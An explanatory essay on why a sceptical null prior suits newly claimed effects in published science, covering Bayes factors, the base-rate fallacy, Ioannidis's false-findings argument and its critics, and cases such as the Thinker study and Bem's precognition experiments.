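# Why doubt is a reasonable starting point for newly claimed effects in published science

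## What it means to start from no effect

A sceptical null prior is the belief, held before looking at a new study's data, that the effect the study claims to have found probably does not exist or is very small. Someone who adopts one gives up that belief only as evidence comes in. The idea belongs to Bayesian statistics, which attaches probabilities to hypotheses and revises them as data arrive. It has drawn attention well outside statistics since the replication crisis, the realisation in the 2010s that many published results, above all in psychology and biomedicine, did not reappear when other researchers repeated the studies. When a paper reports a new and surprising effect that passes the usual statistical test, the reader still has to judge how likely it is that the effect is real.

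Suppose the reader has seen a headline about a paper in the journal *Science*. Gervais and Norenzayan (2012), in *Analytic Thinking Promotes Religious Disbelief*, reported that looking at pictures of Rodin's statue *The Thinker* makes people less religious. They reasoned that religious belief relies on intuition, and that seeing a thinking pose prompts analytic thought, which can override intuition. They showed 57 Canadian undergraduates four pictures each, either of *The Thinker* (26 students) or of the *Discobolus*, an ancient statue of a discus thrower (31 students). The students then rated their belief in God from 0 to 100. The average was about 41 in the *Thinker* group and about 62 in the *Discobolus* group (p = 0.03). Three other experiments and a survey in the paper point the same way. A full appraisal would count them, but the reader has only the headline result.

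### What p = 0.03 means

The *effect* here is the drop in belief that the pictures supposedly cause. The *null hypothesis* is that there is no such effect, and a *point null* is the strict version, in which the difference is exactly zero. *Effect size* is the size of the difference, usually on a scale that lets readers compare studies. Gervais and Norenzayan used Cohen's d, the gap between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation (spread) of individual scores. A gap of 20 points and a standard deviation of about 34 give d = 0.6, which is large for such a slight intervention.

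The *p-value* is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis were true. If the pictures did nothing, about three in a hundred experiments like this one would still show a gap at least this big in one direction or the other, through the luck of who landed in which group. Researchers compare the p-value with a *significance threshold*, or *alpha*, usually 0.05, and call results below it significant. Alpha is also the false positive rate of an unbiased test, so with an alpha of 0.05, 5% of tests come out significant when there is no effect.

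*Power* is the probability that a study gives a significant result when the effect is real. It depends on the size of the effect and the number of participants. Autzen (2022) notes in *Is the replication crisis a base-rate fallacy?* that biomedical researchers typically regard a power of 0.8 or more as adequate. If *The Thinker* really lowered belief by half a standard deviation, an experiment with 57 people would reach significance a little less than half the time.

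A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.03 therefore does not mean that a finding has a 3% chance of being a fluke and a 97% chance of being real. Calculating the chance that it is real also requires an estimate of how likely the effect was before the study.

### Prior odds and the Bayes factor

That ingredient is the *prior*, the probability the reader gave to the hypothesis before seeing the data. The *posterior* is the probability after taking the data into account. Both are easier to handle as *odds*, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The *Bayes factor* is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Bayes' rule then takes one line:

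posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

or, writing H1 for "there is an effect" and H0 for "there is none",

P(H1 | data) / P(H0 | data) = [P(H1) / P(H0)] × [P(data | H1) / P(data | H0)]

This comes from applying Bayes' theorem to each hypothesis and dividing one result by the other. The overall probability of the data appears in both and cancels.

Suppose the reader gives the *Thinker* effect a prior of 10%, and thinks that real effects of this kind tend to be around half a standard deviation. On those assumptions, the data are about three times as probable if there is an effect as if there is none. Prior odds of 1 to 9 become posterior odds of 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. The experiment has more than doubled the reader's credence, but the effect still probably isn't real. A reader who began at even odds would end at 3 to 1, or 75%, with the same data.

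### The Harvard question

People often leave out the prior odds, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. The *base rate* is how common something is before any test of the particular case, such as the share of people who have a disease or, in research, the share of tested hypotheses that are true.

In the best-known demonstration, from 1978, researchers gave sixty Harvard medical students and doctors a short problem, reprinted in Johnson and Tubau's *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (2015). A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. How likely is it that someone with a positive result has the disease? Almost half answered 95%. Eleven gave the right answer, about 2%.

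*Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*, in Science News, counts the cases. Among 1,000 people tested, about 50 healthy people and the one sick person test positive, so 1 in 51 positives is a true case. The odds form gives about the same result. Bird (2021), in *Understanding the Replication Crisis as a Base Rate Fallacy*, assumes the test is 95% accurate for both the sick and the healthy, since the original wording does not mention how often it misses a real case. The Bayes factor of a positive result is then 95% divided by 5%, or 19. Prior odds of 1 to 999 become 19 to 999, a probability of about 1.9%. The test is informative, since a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 19, but those odds were tiny to begin with.

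The format of the question matters a good deal. Johnson and Tubau report that when another team rewrote the problem in whole numbers ("out of every 1000 people"), 72% of respondents solved it. People still struggle when the numbers are percentages. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight such problems to 30 physicians and 56 students, and between 65% and 93% of the answers were wrong, depending on the problem.

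Hefter and colleagues also use an example from Germany's public health institute to show the effect of the base rate. A rapid Covid test detects 80% of infections and correctly gives a negative result to 98% of uninfected people, so a positive result has a Bayes factor of 40 whatever the infection rate. When 5 people in 10,000 are infected, a positive result means a 2% chance of infection. When 1 in 10 is infected, it means an 81.6% chance.

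A significance test is like a medical test. Alpha is its false positive rate, power is its rate of catching real effects, and the share of significant findings that are true (the positive predictive value) falls as the base rate falls. The comparison is imperfect because nobody keeps a count of how many hypotheses are true. In the medical case, as Autzen points out, the prior is uncontroversial because there are counts of how many people have the disease.

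### A lump on zero, or a narrow curve around it

Starting from "no effect" can mean different things. One approach is to put some probability, say 90%, on the effect being exactly zero and spread the remaining 10% over effects of various sizes. The reader with odds of 1 to 9 did this, and so in substance does Bird, whose calculations treat each hypothesis as either true or false. The result is a probability that there is any effect at all.

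The other reader starts with a narrow bell curve centred on zero and puts no special weight on exactly zero, so small effects in either direction are likely and large ones rare. *A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies* (2018) uses a sceptical prior of this kind, a normal distribution around zero that represents doubts about large effects. Combining it with a study's data pulls the estimated effect towards zero. If the curve has a standard deviation of 0.2 on the scale of Cohen's d, the published effect of 0.6 shrinks to about 0.2. This reader ends up roughly 90% sure that *The Thinker* lowers belief at least slightly, whereas the reader with the lump at zero, also a sceptic, is 75% sure that it does nothing.

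The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance for drug companies, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), describes sceptical priors as expressing doubt about "very large treatment effects". The agency suggests using them where several closely related drugs have already failed, or where a new drug is unlikely to offer more than a small improvement on an existing one. It says they have not been standard practice in drug development.

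Choosing the width of the curve can look arbitrary. Instead of picking a prior, the analyst can run the calculation backwards and work out which sceptical curve would be just narrow enough to make the significant result non-significant. Matthews proposed this method in 2001, and *The Assessment of Intrinsic Credibility and a New Argument for p<0.005* (2018) develops it for claims with no earlier support. For the *Thinker* experiment that curve is wide, with 95% of its probability between roughly minus one and plus one standard deviation, so even someone quite open to large effects would still be unable to rule out zero after adding these data. Matthews considers a new claim intrinsically credible only if its estimate falls outside that range, and the experiment's estimate of 0.6 falls well inside it. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (2021) sets out a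 refinement by Held that amounts to requiring a p-value of 0.0056 or lower.

### Low credence is not rejection

A prior of 10% leaves room for the claim to be true, and strong evidence can overcome the initial doubt. A Bayes factor of 100 would turn odds of 1 to 9 into 100 to 9, a probability of about 92%. Only a prior of exactly zero could not be changed by any amount of data, because zero times any Bayes factor is still zero.

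A low prior is also no reason to avoid doing the research. Bird quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who urged scientists towards bold ideas while expecting most of them to be false. An unlikely claim can be worth testing if it would matter if true and the test is cheap. If anything, the sceptic has more reason than the believer to want a second experiment, since the believer thinks the matter is settled.

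In *Direct replication of Gervais & Norenzayan (2012)*, Sanchez, Sundermeier and colleagues (2017) repeated the *Thinker* experiment with the same images and more than 900 participants, and published their plan before collecting any data. They found a difference of d = 0.07 in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.12 in the predicted direction to 0.25 in the opposite one, which excludes an effect near 0.6. In a blog post, *post publication peer review*, Gervais called his own experiment an "old, small, cute, barely significant study". After a further failed replication, he and Norenzayan wrote in *Analytic atheism revisited* that they "no longer have confidence" in the finding. Bird would add that none of this reflects badly on them, because competent researchers who test unlikely ideas will sometimes get false positives.

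Another claim in the same 2012 paper held up better. In their survey of 179 students, Gervais and Norenzayan found that people who reason more analytically tend to be somewhat less religious. Sanchez and colleagues cite later replications and a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) that support this weak correlation. More recently, *Reflective thinking predicts disbelief in God across 19 countries* reported it in a much wider sample, but found no sign that prompting people to reflect lowers their belief. In 2012 the correlation already had some evidence behind it and the *Thinker* effect had next to none, so a reader who considered priors would have trusted the correlation more from the start. This is only one example, but a reader who dismissed the whole paper because its headline sounded odd would have rejected a result that lasted.

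People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about where to start. Bird and others who argue from base rates think that few of the hypotheses scientists test are true, at least in fields such as psychology and biomedicine, while Autzen replies that the share varies greatly between kinds of research. Replications can help to show whether surprising claims fail more often than expected ones. The psychologists Paul Meehl and Jacob Cohen argued that a difference of exactly zero hardly ever exists, at least outside controlled experiments. If they are right, it is unrealistic to put a lump of probability on zero. Other critics doubt that hypotheses have base rates in the sense that diseases do. Anyone who presumes no effect will also overlook some real ones, so the disagreement is partly about whether it is worse to believe in an effect that doesn't exist or to miss one that does.

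## The base-rate argument for doubting published findings

The base-rate argument applies the reasoning used for medical tests to significance tests. If few of the hypotheses that scientists test are true, many significant findings will be false positives, even if every researcher works carefully.

Browner and Newman (1987) made a version of this argument to doctors in *Are All Significant P Values Created Equal?* They matched the parts of a study to the parts of a diagnostic test and told readers to ask for the "predictive value of a positive study". One of their examples was a 1981 paper that linked drinking two or more cups of coffee a day with pancreatic cancer. The paper described the link as unexpected, which Browner and Newman took as a sign of a very low prior probability. Later studies, including one by the same researchers, failed to confirm the link. Browner and Newman also noted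 a weakness in the comparison with diagnostic tests, which is that it is hard to say which hypotheses are similar enough to share a base rate.

*Sifting the evidence* (Sterne and Davey Smith, 2001) presented the argument as a simple count of true and false hypotheses. Wacholder and colleagues brought it to genetic epidemiology in 2004 under the name "false positive report probability". The argument became famous when *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) applied it to biomedical research as a whole and stated that the claim in its title "can be proven".

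### Counting a thousand hypotheses

Suppose researchers in a field test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their studies have a power of 0.8 and use the usual alpha of 0.05. They will detect 80 of the 100 real effects and also get a significant result for 5% of the 900 false hypotheses, which is 45. That makes 125 significant findings, of which 80 are true, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 64%. The other 36% are false, even though each test of a false hypothesis had only a 5% chance of giving a significant result.

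The general formula comes from the same count. Let R be the prior odds, the number of true hypotheses divided by the number of false ones, which here is 100/900 or 1/9. For every false hypothesis there are R true ones. Each false hypothesis produces on average alpha false positives, and the R true ones produce power × R true positives. Hence

PPV = (power × R) / (power × R + alpha)

With the numbers above, power × R is 0.8/9, or about 0.089, and 0.089 / (0.089 + 0.05) is 0.64. This is Bayes' rule again, since a significant result has a Bayes factor of power divided by alpha, here 16, which multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 9 to give 16 to 9.

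If the studies are small, with a power of 0.2, they detect only 20 of the 100 real effects but still produce 45 false positives, so the PPV falls to 31%. By this arithmetic, a significant result is less likely to reflect a real effect when it comes from a small study, although people sometimes think such a result is especially solid.

Nobody knows the base rate or the power exactly, and Schad and Vasishth (2019) accounted for that uncertainty in *The posterior probability of a null hypothesis given a statistically significant result*. They gave the null hypothesis a prior probability between 83% and 97% and set power at 30%, which they consider common in psycholinguistics. After a significant result, the null still had a probability between 45% and 82%. When they also let the power vary, the range widened to 40–90%. On those assumptions, a reader can't tell with any confidence from a significant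 result whether the effect exists.

### Adding bias

The calculation so far applies to researchers who run one planned test per hypothesis and report it faithfully. Ioannidis adds a quantity *u*, the proportion of analyses that should have been negative but are published as positive findings. This can happen when researchers leave out certain patients, search through subgroups after seeing the data, redefine the disease or change the outcome they measure. Ioannidis assumes that *u* is the same for true and false hypotheses, since researchers usually can't tell which is which.

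Take the field with 1,000 hypotheses and a power of 0.8, and set *u* at 0.10. The tests missed 20 real effects, and researchers now report 2 of them as positive, which makes 82 true findings. The tests also correctly gave a negative result for 855 false hypotheses, and researchers report 85.5 of those (on average) as positive, which makes 130.5 false findings. The PPV drops from 64% to 39%. In the formula, power becomes power + *u*(1 − power), and alpha becomes alpha + *u*(1 − alpha):

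PPV = R[power + u(1 − power)] / (R[power + u(1 − power)] + alpha + u(1 − alpha))

Even a *u* of 0.10 raises the false positive rate from 5% to 14.5%. This adds many false findings because most hypotheses in such a field are false, so bias can turn many correct negative results into false positives.

Ioannidis then chose values of the prior, the power and *u* for several kinds of study. The table lists these values and the resulting PPV. The last column shows the PPV when *u* is zero, a comparison that Goodman and Greenland, two critics of the paper, added later.

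| Type of study | Prior | Power | *u* | PPV | PPV if *u* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good randomised trial | 50% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 85% | 94% |
| Meta-analysis of good randomised trials | 67% | 0.95 | 0.30 | 85% | 97% |
| Meta-analysis of small, inconclusive studies | 25% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 41% | 84% |
| Small early-phase trial, well run | 17% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 23% | 44% |
| Small early-phase trial, badly run | 17% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 17% | 44% |
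| Exploratory epidemiology, adequate power | 9% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 20% | 62% |
| Exploratory epidemiology, low power | 9% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 12% | 29% |
| Mass screening, limited bias | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15% | 0.4% |
| Mass screening, heavy bias | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Mass screening here means something like testing 30,000 genes of which perhaps 30 matter. All the inputs are Ioannidis's judgements of what is typical, not measurements. With these inputs, a finding is more likely to be true than false only if it comes from a good randomised trial or a meta-analysis that pools such trials. Ioannidis therefore concludes that most findings are false for most research designs.

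The formula also implies that findings deserve less trust when studies and effects are small, when researchers test many relationships with little preselection, and when they have a lot of freedom in how they analyse the data. Ioannidis adds financial interests and attachment to a theory, which would raise *u*.

Ioannidis considers the extreme case of a "null field", in which there are no true effects to find. Suppose diet has no effect on the risk of a certain tumour, but published studies link 60 nutrients to it, each time reporting a risk 20% to 40% higher in one intake group than in another. The sizes of these effects then measure only how biased the literature is. In fields where few hypotheses are true, very large and highly significant effects may therefore be a reason to look for mistakes.

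### An honest scientist who is often wrong

Bird reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any bias. He first imagines a Dr M, whose wild ideas are true one time in 1,000. Dr M tests them with proper methods that are 95% accurate, and about 2% of his positive results are true, as in the Harvard disease problem. Bird then gives a more realistic example, Prof. S, who works in a new and difficult area with little established theory. One in ten of her hypotheses is true, and her tests are also 95% accurate, meaning they have a power of 0.95 and an alpha of 0.05.

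Prof. S tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. She correctly confirms 95 of the true ones and wrongly confirms 45 of the 900 false ones, so about a third of her 140 positive results are false. When other scientists repeat those 140 experiments, roughly a third will fail, and people may wrongly conclude that she is careless.

Many reformers blame low power for the replication crisis, but more power would barely help Prof. S. With perfect power, she would confirm all 100 true hypotheses but still wrongly confirm 45 false ones, raising her PPV from 68% to 69%. Even if her power fell to 0.5, her PPV would be 53%. Power changes only the number of true positives, so the 45 false positives would remain. Bird accepts that power matters more in fields where it is very low. Going from 0.2 to 0.8, with the same base rate, roughly doubles the PPV from a third to two-thirds. Some parts of psychology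 and neuroscience do seem to work at a power of around 0.2 when effects are small, so Bird is describing a limit on what better-powered studies can do.

Lowering alpha directly reduces false positives. Prof. S has 95 true positives, so for only 5% of her findings to be false, she can have 5 false positives. With 900 false hypotheses, that requires an alpha of 5/900, or about 0.0056. (Held's threshold for intrinsic credibility is also 0.0056, but that is a coincidence, since his calculation involves no base rate.) To keep her power at 0.95, Prof. S would need about 50% more participants per study. Sterne and Davey Smith calculate that even going from 0.05 to 0.001 never requires more than 2.82 times as many participants for the same power. The share of false findings falls by a much larger factor, from 36% to about 1% in their table for a field with 10% true hypotheses and a power of 0.8.

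Physicists already work this way. They usually claim the discovery of a particle only when the data lie five standard deviations from what they would expect if the particle did not exist. Bird writes that a false hypothesis would pass this threshold about once in 3 million tests. Physicists search enormous amounts of noisy data for unexpected bumps, and several bumps at three standard deviations disappeared when more data came in.

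Autzen replies to Bird that this picture leaves out selective reporting, for which there is good evidence. He cites a comparison by Kaplan and Irvin of large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, 57% of 30 trials reported a benefit. From 2000 on, when researchers had to register their plans in advance, only 8% of 25 trials did. Registering a plan doesn't make a hypothesis less likely to be true, so if registration caused the drop, the earlier trials owed much of their success to flexible reporting. Other things may also have changed around 2000, such as the quality of the standard treatments used for comparison. Still, a fall that large is hard to explain with a model that leaves out bias. Bird claims only that the replication crisis would have happened to some extent without bad practice, not that bad practice is rare. His arithmetic establishes that claim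 for any field with a base rate like Prof. S's.

### Goodman and Greenland's objections

The best-known criticism came from the biostatistician Steven Goodman and the epidemiologist Sander Greenland. In 2007 they published a letter in the same journal as Ioannidis's paper, under the same main title, and a fuller version, *Assessing the Unreliability of the Medical Literature*. They agree that more of the medical literature is false than many people suspect, but they reject the claim that anyone has proved most of it false.

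#### Circularity

Goodman and Greenland point out that in Ioannidis's table, only study types that started with a prior of 50% or more end with a PPV above 50%. Ioannidis assumes that most hypotheses are false, weakens the evidence from every study, and then concludes that most findings are false.

Ioannidis (2007) replied that the values in the table range from 0.1% to 85%, so the model does separate good evidence from bad. He also quoted Greenland's own earlier defence of Bayesian priors as no more questionable than the assumptions behind conventional statistics. That doesn't quite meet the objection, because Goodman and Greenland use Bayes' theorem themselves and want evidence for these particular priors. Calling the argument "circular" is a little harsh, because the formula is sound and somebody who thinks 40% of hypotheses are true can put in 40%. But the formula only shows what follows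 from a base rate, so the word "proven" was a mistake. Bird is careful not to use Ioannidis's conclusion as evidence that few hypotheses are true, since Ioannidis reached it by a similar argument.

Ioannidis's better answer is that observed refutation rates for different research designs fit his estimates only when they include bias. His evidence is his own study of highly cited clinical papers. Bird reports that, of the 45 papers that claimed an effective treatment, later and better studies contradicted 16% and found a weaker effect in another 16%, while 44% held up and most of the rest went unchallenged. These figures combine different designs, and highly cited papers aren't typical of published research. They show that prominent findings fail fairly often, but not that most published findings are false.

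#### The bias term

Goodman and Greenland's strongest objection concerns Ioannidis's bias term, *u*. With a power of 0.8 and no bias, a significant result has a Bayes factor of 16. A *u* of 0.10 cuts it to 5.7, and the 0.30 that Ioannidis assigns to exploratory epidemiology cuts it to 2.6. No study can then change a sceptic's mind very much, however well designed it is.

They also argue that *u* combines practices that do very different amounts of harm. Suppose a trial of a heart drug has deaths as its main outcome and heart function as a secondary one. The drug makes no significant difference to deaths (p = 0.20) but a clear one to heart function (p = 0.001). The investigators might report both results but emphasize heart function, leave out the result on deaths, or manipulate the data on deaths until p = 0.01. Only the last creates false evidence that the drug saves lives. In the other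 two cases the evidence on heart function is genuine, and a penalty for bias would make sense only if the drug could be assumed to have no effect on anything.

Their distinction holds up in the count of 1,000 hypotheses. If researchers hide all their negative results, the 80 true and 45 false positives remain and the PPV is still 64%. It falls only when researchers turn negatives into positives. A common way to do this without fraud is to keep analysing the data on a single hypothesis until something comes out significant. Pollanen (2026), in *The Certainty Bound*, models a researcher who tries one reasonable analysis after another and stops at the first success. If the analyses were independent, three attempts would raise the false positive rate from 5% to 14%, about the same as a *u* of 0.10. In practice, analyses of the same data overlap, so it would take more attempts. Real effects also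 become easier to detect this way, so the PPV falls somewhat less than it does under Ioannidis's formula. A *u* of 0.10 is therefore believable wherever analysts are free to choose how they analyse the data. There is much less support for the 0.30 for well-powered epidemiology and the 0.80 for poorly run trials.

Ioannidis answered that many studies document bias and that ignoring it is no solution. He added that even without bias, the PPV is probably below 50% for most research that is neither randomised nor large. The table's last column shows that this depends on power. For exploratory epidemiology without bias, the PPV is 62% at a power of 0.8 and 29% at a power of 0.2. Autzen also uses Ioannidis's priors without the bias term and concludes that most findings from trials, meta-analyses and exploratory epidemiology are true, but he assumes a power of 0.8 for all three.

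#### Treating all significant results alike

In Ioannidis's calculations, p-values of 0.0001 and 0.04 have the same effect on the PPV because both are below 0.05. Goodman and Greenland object that a very small p-value is much stronger evidence and can make even an unlikely hypothesis credible. Ioannidis replies that his equations work with any alpha, so a reader can use a stricter one. They do, but a stricter alpha hardly helps when the bias term is included. For the meta-analyses of good trials, with a *u* of 0.30, Goodman and Greenland show that the Bayes factor cannot exceed 3.2 even with alpha close to zero.

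They are right, though the correction doesn't always favour the published finding. The *Thinker* experiment had a little under a half chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation. Knowing only that the result was significant would raise a prior of 10% to about 50%, but the actual data, with p = 0.03, raised it only to 25%. The PPV is an average over all significant results, strong and weak, so it is often too high for those with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, which Ioannidis notes were almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies.

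#### Hot fields

Ioannidis also claimed that the more teams work in a field, the less likely its findings are to be true. Goodman and Greenland call this a fallacy. Suppose ten teams each test the same 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of which are true, with a power of 0.8 and a 5% false positive rate. Together they get 800 true positives and 450 false ones, so 64% of the positives are true, the same as with one team.

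Ioannidis's formula instead gives the probability that a hypothesis is true if *at least one* of the ten teams got a significant result. All 100 true hypotheses will meet that condition, but so will about 361 of the 900 false ones, because each of the ten teams could get a false positive. The probability is therefore only 22%. In his reply, Ioannidis defended the formula as a measure of this probability, and it is correct.

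The right number depends on how the reader heard of the finding. A significant study is no less believable just because other teams are working on the same question. But if nine teams don't report their failures and a journal publishes the tenth team's success, the hypothesis has passed only one test out of ten, and 22% is closer to the truth. The claim about hot fields therefore assumes both that many teams are at work and that negative results stay hidden. Both sides recommend judging a question by all the studies on it.

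### When most findings are false

Once the bias term and the base rate are open to dispute, it helps to turn the question around and ask how low the base rate must be for most significant findings to be false. False positives outnumber true ones when (1 − prior) × alpha is greater than prior × power. Rearranged, this gives a theorem in Pollanen's paper. Most significant findings are false if, and only if,

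prior < alpha / (power + alpha)

With an alpha of 0.05 and a power of 0.8, the tipping point is a base rate of 5.9%, or one true hypothesis in 17. With a power of 0.35, which Pollanen thinks was typical of psychology before the recent reforms, it is 12.5%, or one in eight. Bias also raises the tipping point. With a power of 0.8, it is about 15% if *u* is 0.10 and about 28% if *u* is 0.30. So in a field where one hypothesis in ten is true, Ioannidis's title is wrong if studies are large and unbiased, but right if they are small or researchers are flexible with the data.

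Base rates also differ between kinds of research, as Autzen objected to Bird, and Pollanen argues that a field that mixes safe and speculative hypotheses has a "heterogeneity tax". If half the hypotheses have a prior of 2% and half a prior of 18%, the PPVs of the two halves average 51%, compared with 64% for a field where every prior is 10%. But that average is misleading because it weights the halves equally, although the safer one produces nearly three times as many significant findings. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, 100 are still true, and the field still ends up with 80 true and 45 false positives, so the mix makes no difference to the literature as a whole. It matters a great deal to someone reading a particular paper, since a speculative finding has a 25% chance of being true and a safer one 78%. Deciding which group a hypothesis belongs to is a harder problem.

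Pollanen's term "certainty bound" refers to the limit on how much a yes-or-no verdict of significance can raise the prior odds that a hypothesis is true. A significant result multiplies those odds by power divided by alpha. Because power cannot exceed 1, the multiplier cannot exceed 20 when alpha is 0.05, which is where Prof. S's limit of 69% comes from. With a base rate of 5% the limit is 51%, and with 1% it is 17%, no matter how many people take part. For 95% of significant findings to be true with a power of 0.8, 54% of the hypotheses tested would have to be true. Geneticists who scan the whole genome use an alpha of 0.00000005. By the same calculation, they can reach 95% even if only one hypothesis in 840,000 is true. The bound doesn't apply to a reader who uses the full data instead of the verdict.

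Alpha may understate the false positive rate in observational research, where nobody assigns people to groups at random. Browner and Newman mention the association between carrying matches and lung cancer, which exists because smokers carry matches. A very large study would detect that association almost every time, although matches don't cause cancer. The false positive rate for the hypothesis that they do is then close to 100%, so a significant result is no evidence for it. Pollanen proves more generally that when such a hidden cause persists, the PPV falls back to the prior as the sample grows.

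Of the possible remedies, Pollanen most recommends repeating the study. Suppose the researchers who tested 1,000 hypotheses repeat every significant study once, with the same power of 0.8, and accept a finding only if both results are significant. Of the 100 real effects, 64 pass twice. Of the 900 false hypotheses, 45 pass the first time and about 2 pass again. The PPV rises from 64% to 97%, but the researchers miss 36 real effects instead of 20. This assumes that the two studies err independently. If the second team copies a flaw in the first team's materials, or studies the same unusual group of people, the repeat raises the PPV less.

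## Why a surprising claim starts lower than an expected one

Hypotheses in the same field can differ enormously in how likely they are, so the field's base rate may be a poor guide to the claim in any one paper. Many readers give a surprising claim less credit than one they expected. This works if the claim is improbable given what scientists already have good evidence for, but it works badly if the claim is surprising only because the reader has never heard of such a thing.

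### Improbable or just unfamiliar

In 2016 physicists announced the first direct detection of gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space. Most people who read the news had probably never heard of them. But as Bird points out, physicists widely expected the waves to exist, because Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts them and has a lot of independent support, so the claim had a high prior.

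A blog post, *In Defense of Prior Probability* (2015), gives an everyday example. Your spouse comes home with a dent in the car and blood and brown hair on the fender. You will probably believe them if they say they hit a deer, but you will want more evidence if they say they hit a bigfoot, even though the dent, blood and hair are the same.

A claim is surprising in this sense when it is improbable and a rival explanation that is not too far-fetched would account for the evidence just as well. Any particular order of a shuffled deck of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet nobody doubts a friend who reads out the jumbled order they just dealt. If the friend reports dealing every suit in perfect sequence, people suspect that nobody shuffled the deck. A reader's comment on Mark Xu's blog post *Strong Evidence is Common* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who calls claims like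 the second one "fishy". A surprising finding in a journal usually has such a rival explanation, since chance or a flexible analysis could have produced the same paper.

### Distance from tested theory

Bird attributes differences in base rates to where hypotheses come from. For example, physicists proposed the Higgs boson in the 1960s as part of what became the standard model of particle physics, one of the best-confirmed theories in science. By 2012 the boson was the model's last unverified part. Physicists also knew what kind of experiment would reveal the particle if it existed, and most expected to find it.

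Bird contrasts this with bapineuzumab, an antibody against the amyloid plaques that build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The drug went through two major trials in 2012. The case for it relied on the theory that these plaques cause the mental decline. There was evidence for that theory, but some researchers thought that tangles of another protein, tau, mattered as much or more. Even if the theory was right, an antibody might not remove enough plaque, early enough, to help anyone. Bird calls the hypothesis "at best a reasonable hope", and the trials found no benefit to patients.

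The prior of a hypothesis is roughly the probability that the underlying theory is right, multiplied by the probability that the hypothesis is true if the theory is. (Strictly, one should add the small chance that the hypothesis is true although the theory is wrong.) Bird gives no figures, but suppose both probabilities are 95% for the Higgs boson, which makes the prior about 90%. If the amyloid theory had a 50% chance of being right, and the drug a 20% chance of working if it was, the prior was about 10%. A claim can therefore start low because the theory behind it is doubtful or because the claim is many steps away from the theory.

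Much of social psychology has no general theory to derive hypotheses from, so researchers often work from analogies. Bird mentions a study of whether people are more creative when they sit outside a large box than inside it, a literal version of "thinking outside the box." Another study tested whether people standing in a higher place behave more virtuously. Bird considers these ideas legitimate to test, but sees no reason to expect them to be true.

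Analogies become a bigger problem when the finding they start from is false. In 2010 Carney and others reported that people who adopt expansive "power poses" feel more powerful, take more risks and show hormonal changes. They based the idea partly on an earlier finding that contracting the muscles used in smiling makes people enjoy things more. A much larger study later confirmed the feelings of power but found no change in risk-taking or hormones, and the smiling result failed when other researchers repeated the experiment. Bird calls the way false findings lead to more false hypotheses the "falsity feedback effect". If a hypothesis modelled on a true finding has a 30% chance of being true, and one modelled on a false finding has a 5% chance, then a field in which 64% of findings are true will have a base rate of 21% for its next round of hypotheses. If only 31% are true, the base rate will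 be 13%.

All this evidence for low base rates is indirect, as Bird admits. Inferring the base rate from the number of failed replications would assume the explanation he is trying to establish. Readers can still apply his account to a particular paper by checking what reason the authors cite for expecting the effect and whether that reason has held up.

### Why "no effect" can deserve real probability

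A reader might wonder why "there is no effect" should get a large share of the probability when it is only one of infinitely many possible effect sizes. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys offered an answer in 1921, arguing that simple laws must start with a nonzero prior probability because otherwise no amount of evidence could make scientists believe one.

Suppose there are a million crows, and before seeing any you consider every possible number of black ones, from none to a million, equally likely. You then look at 1,000 crows at random and all are black. The probability that the next one is black is 99.9%, but the probability that *all* the crows are black is 1,001 in 1,000,001, or about 0.1%. You would have to inspect half of all the crows, and find them all black, before the law that all crows are black became more likely than not. If a law instead says that a continuous quantity has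 one exact value, such as an effect of exactly zero, a smooth prior gives it zero probability, and no amount of data can raise it.

Scientists come to believe general laws from limited samples, so Wrinch and Jeffreys concluded that their priors can't be spread evenly over all possible proportions. If you give "all crows are black" a prior of 1% and then see 1,000 crows, all black, your credence rises to about 91%, because that observation is 1,001 times as probable under the law as under an alternative that treats every proportion of black crows as equally likely. Jeffreys later built significance tests on this idea, with half of the prior probability on the null hypothesis.

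The argument shows that a simple law needs some prior probability, but not that it needs most of it. A law gets most of it by surviving many tests, and its posterior after those tests becomes its prior when someone makes a new, contrary claim. The argument is also more convincing for some null hypotheses than for others. "Nobody can sense the future" is a law, and Rouder and Morey, in *An Assessment of The Evidence For Feeling The Future*, describe null hypotheses of this kind as useful statements of "invariance and constraint". "These two groups of people have exactly the same average attitude" is much less clearly a law.

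David Hume argued in 1748 that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. In effect, this compares the prior probability of the event with the chance of a false report. Laplace held that stranger claims need stronger evidence, and the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised this idea with the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence".

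### Daryl Bem's experiments on precognition

*Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011), published in a leading journal of social psychology, was a test of this principle. It reported nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, on whether future events can influence people now. Daryl Bem, a psychologist at Cornell University, reversed the order of well-established psychological effects, so that participants responded before the event that was supposed to influence them.

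In the first experiment, 100 students saw two curtains on a screen and clicked on the one they felt had a picture behind it. The computer chose the picture and its position only after the click. When the picture was erotic, the students picked the right curtain 53.1% of the time, while guessing would give 50% (one-sided p = 0.01, d = 0.25). For other pictures they scored 49.8%. In the eighth experiment, students saw 48 words and typed all they could remember. The computer then picked 24 words at random for them to practise. They had remembered slightly more of the words they were about to practise than of the others (p = 0.029).

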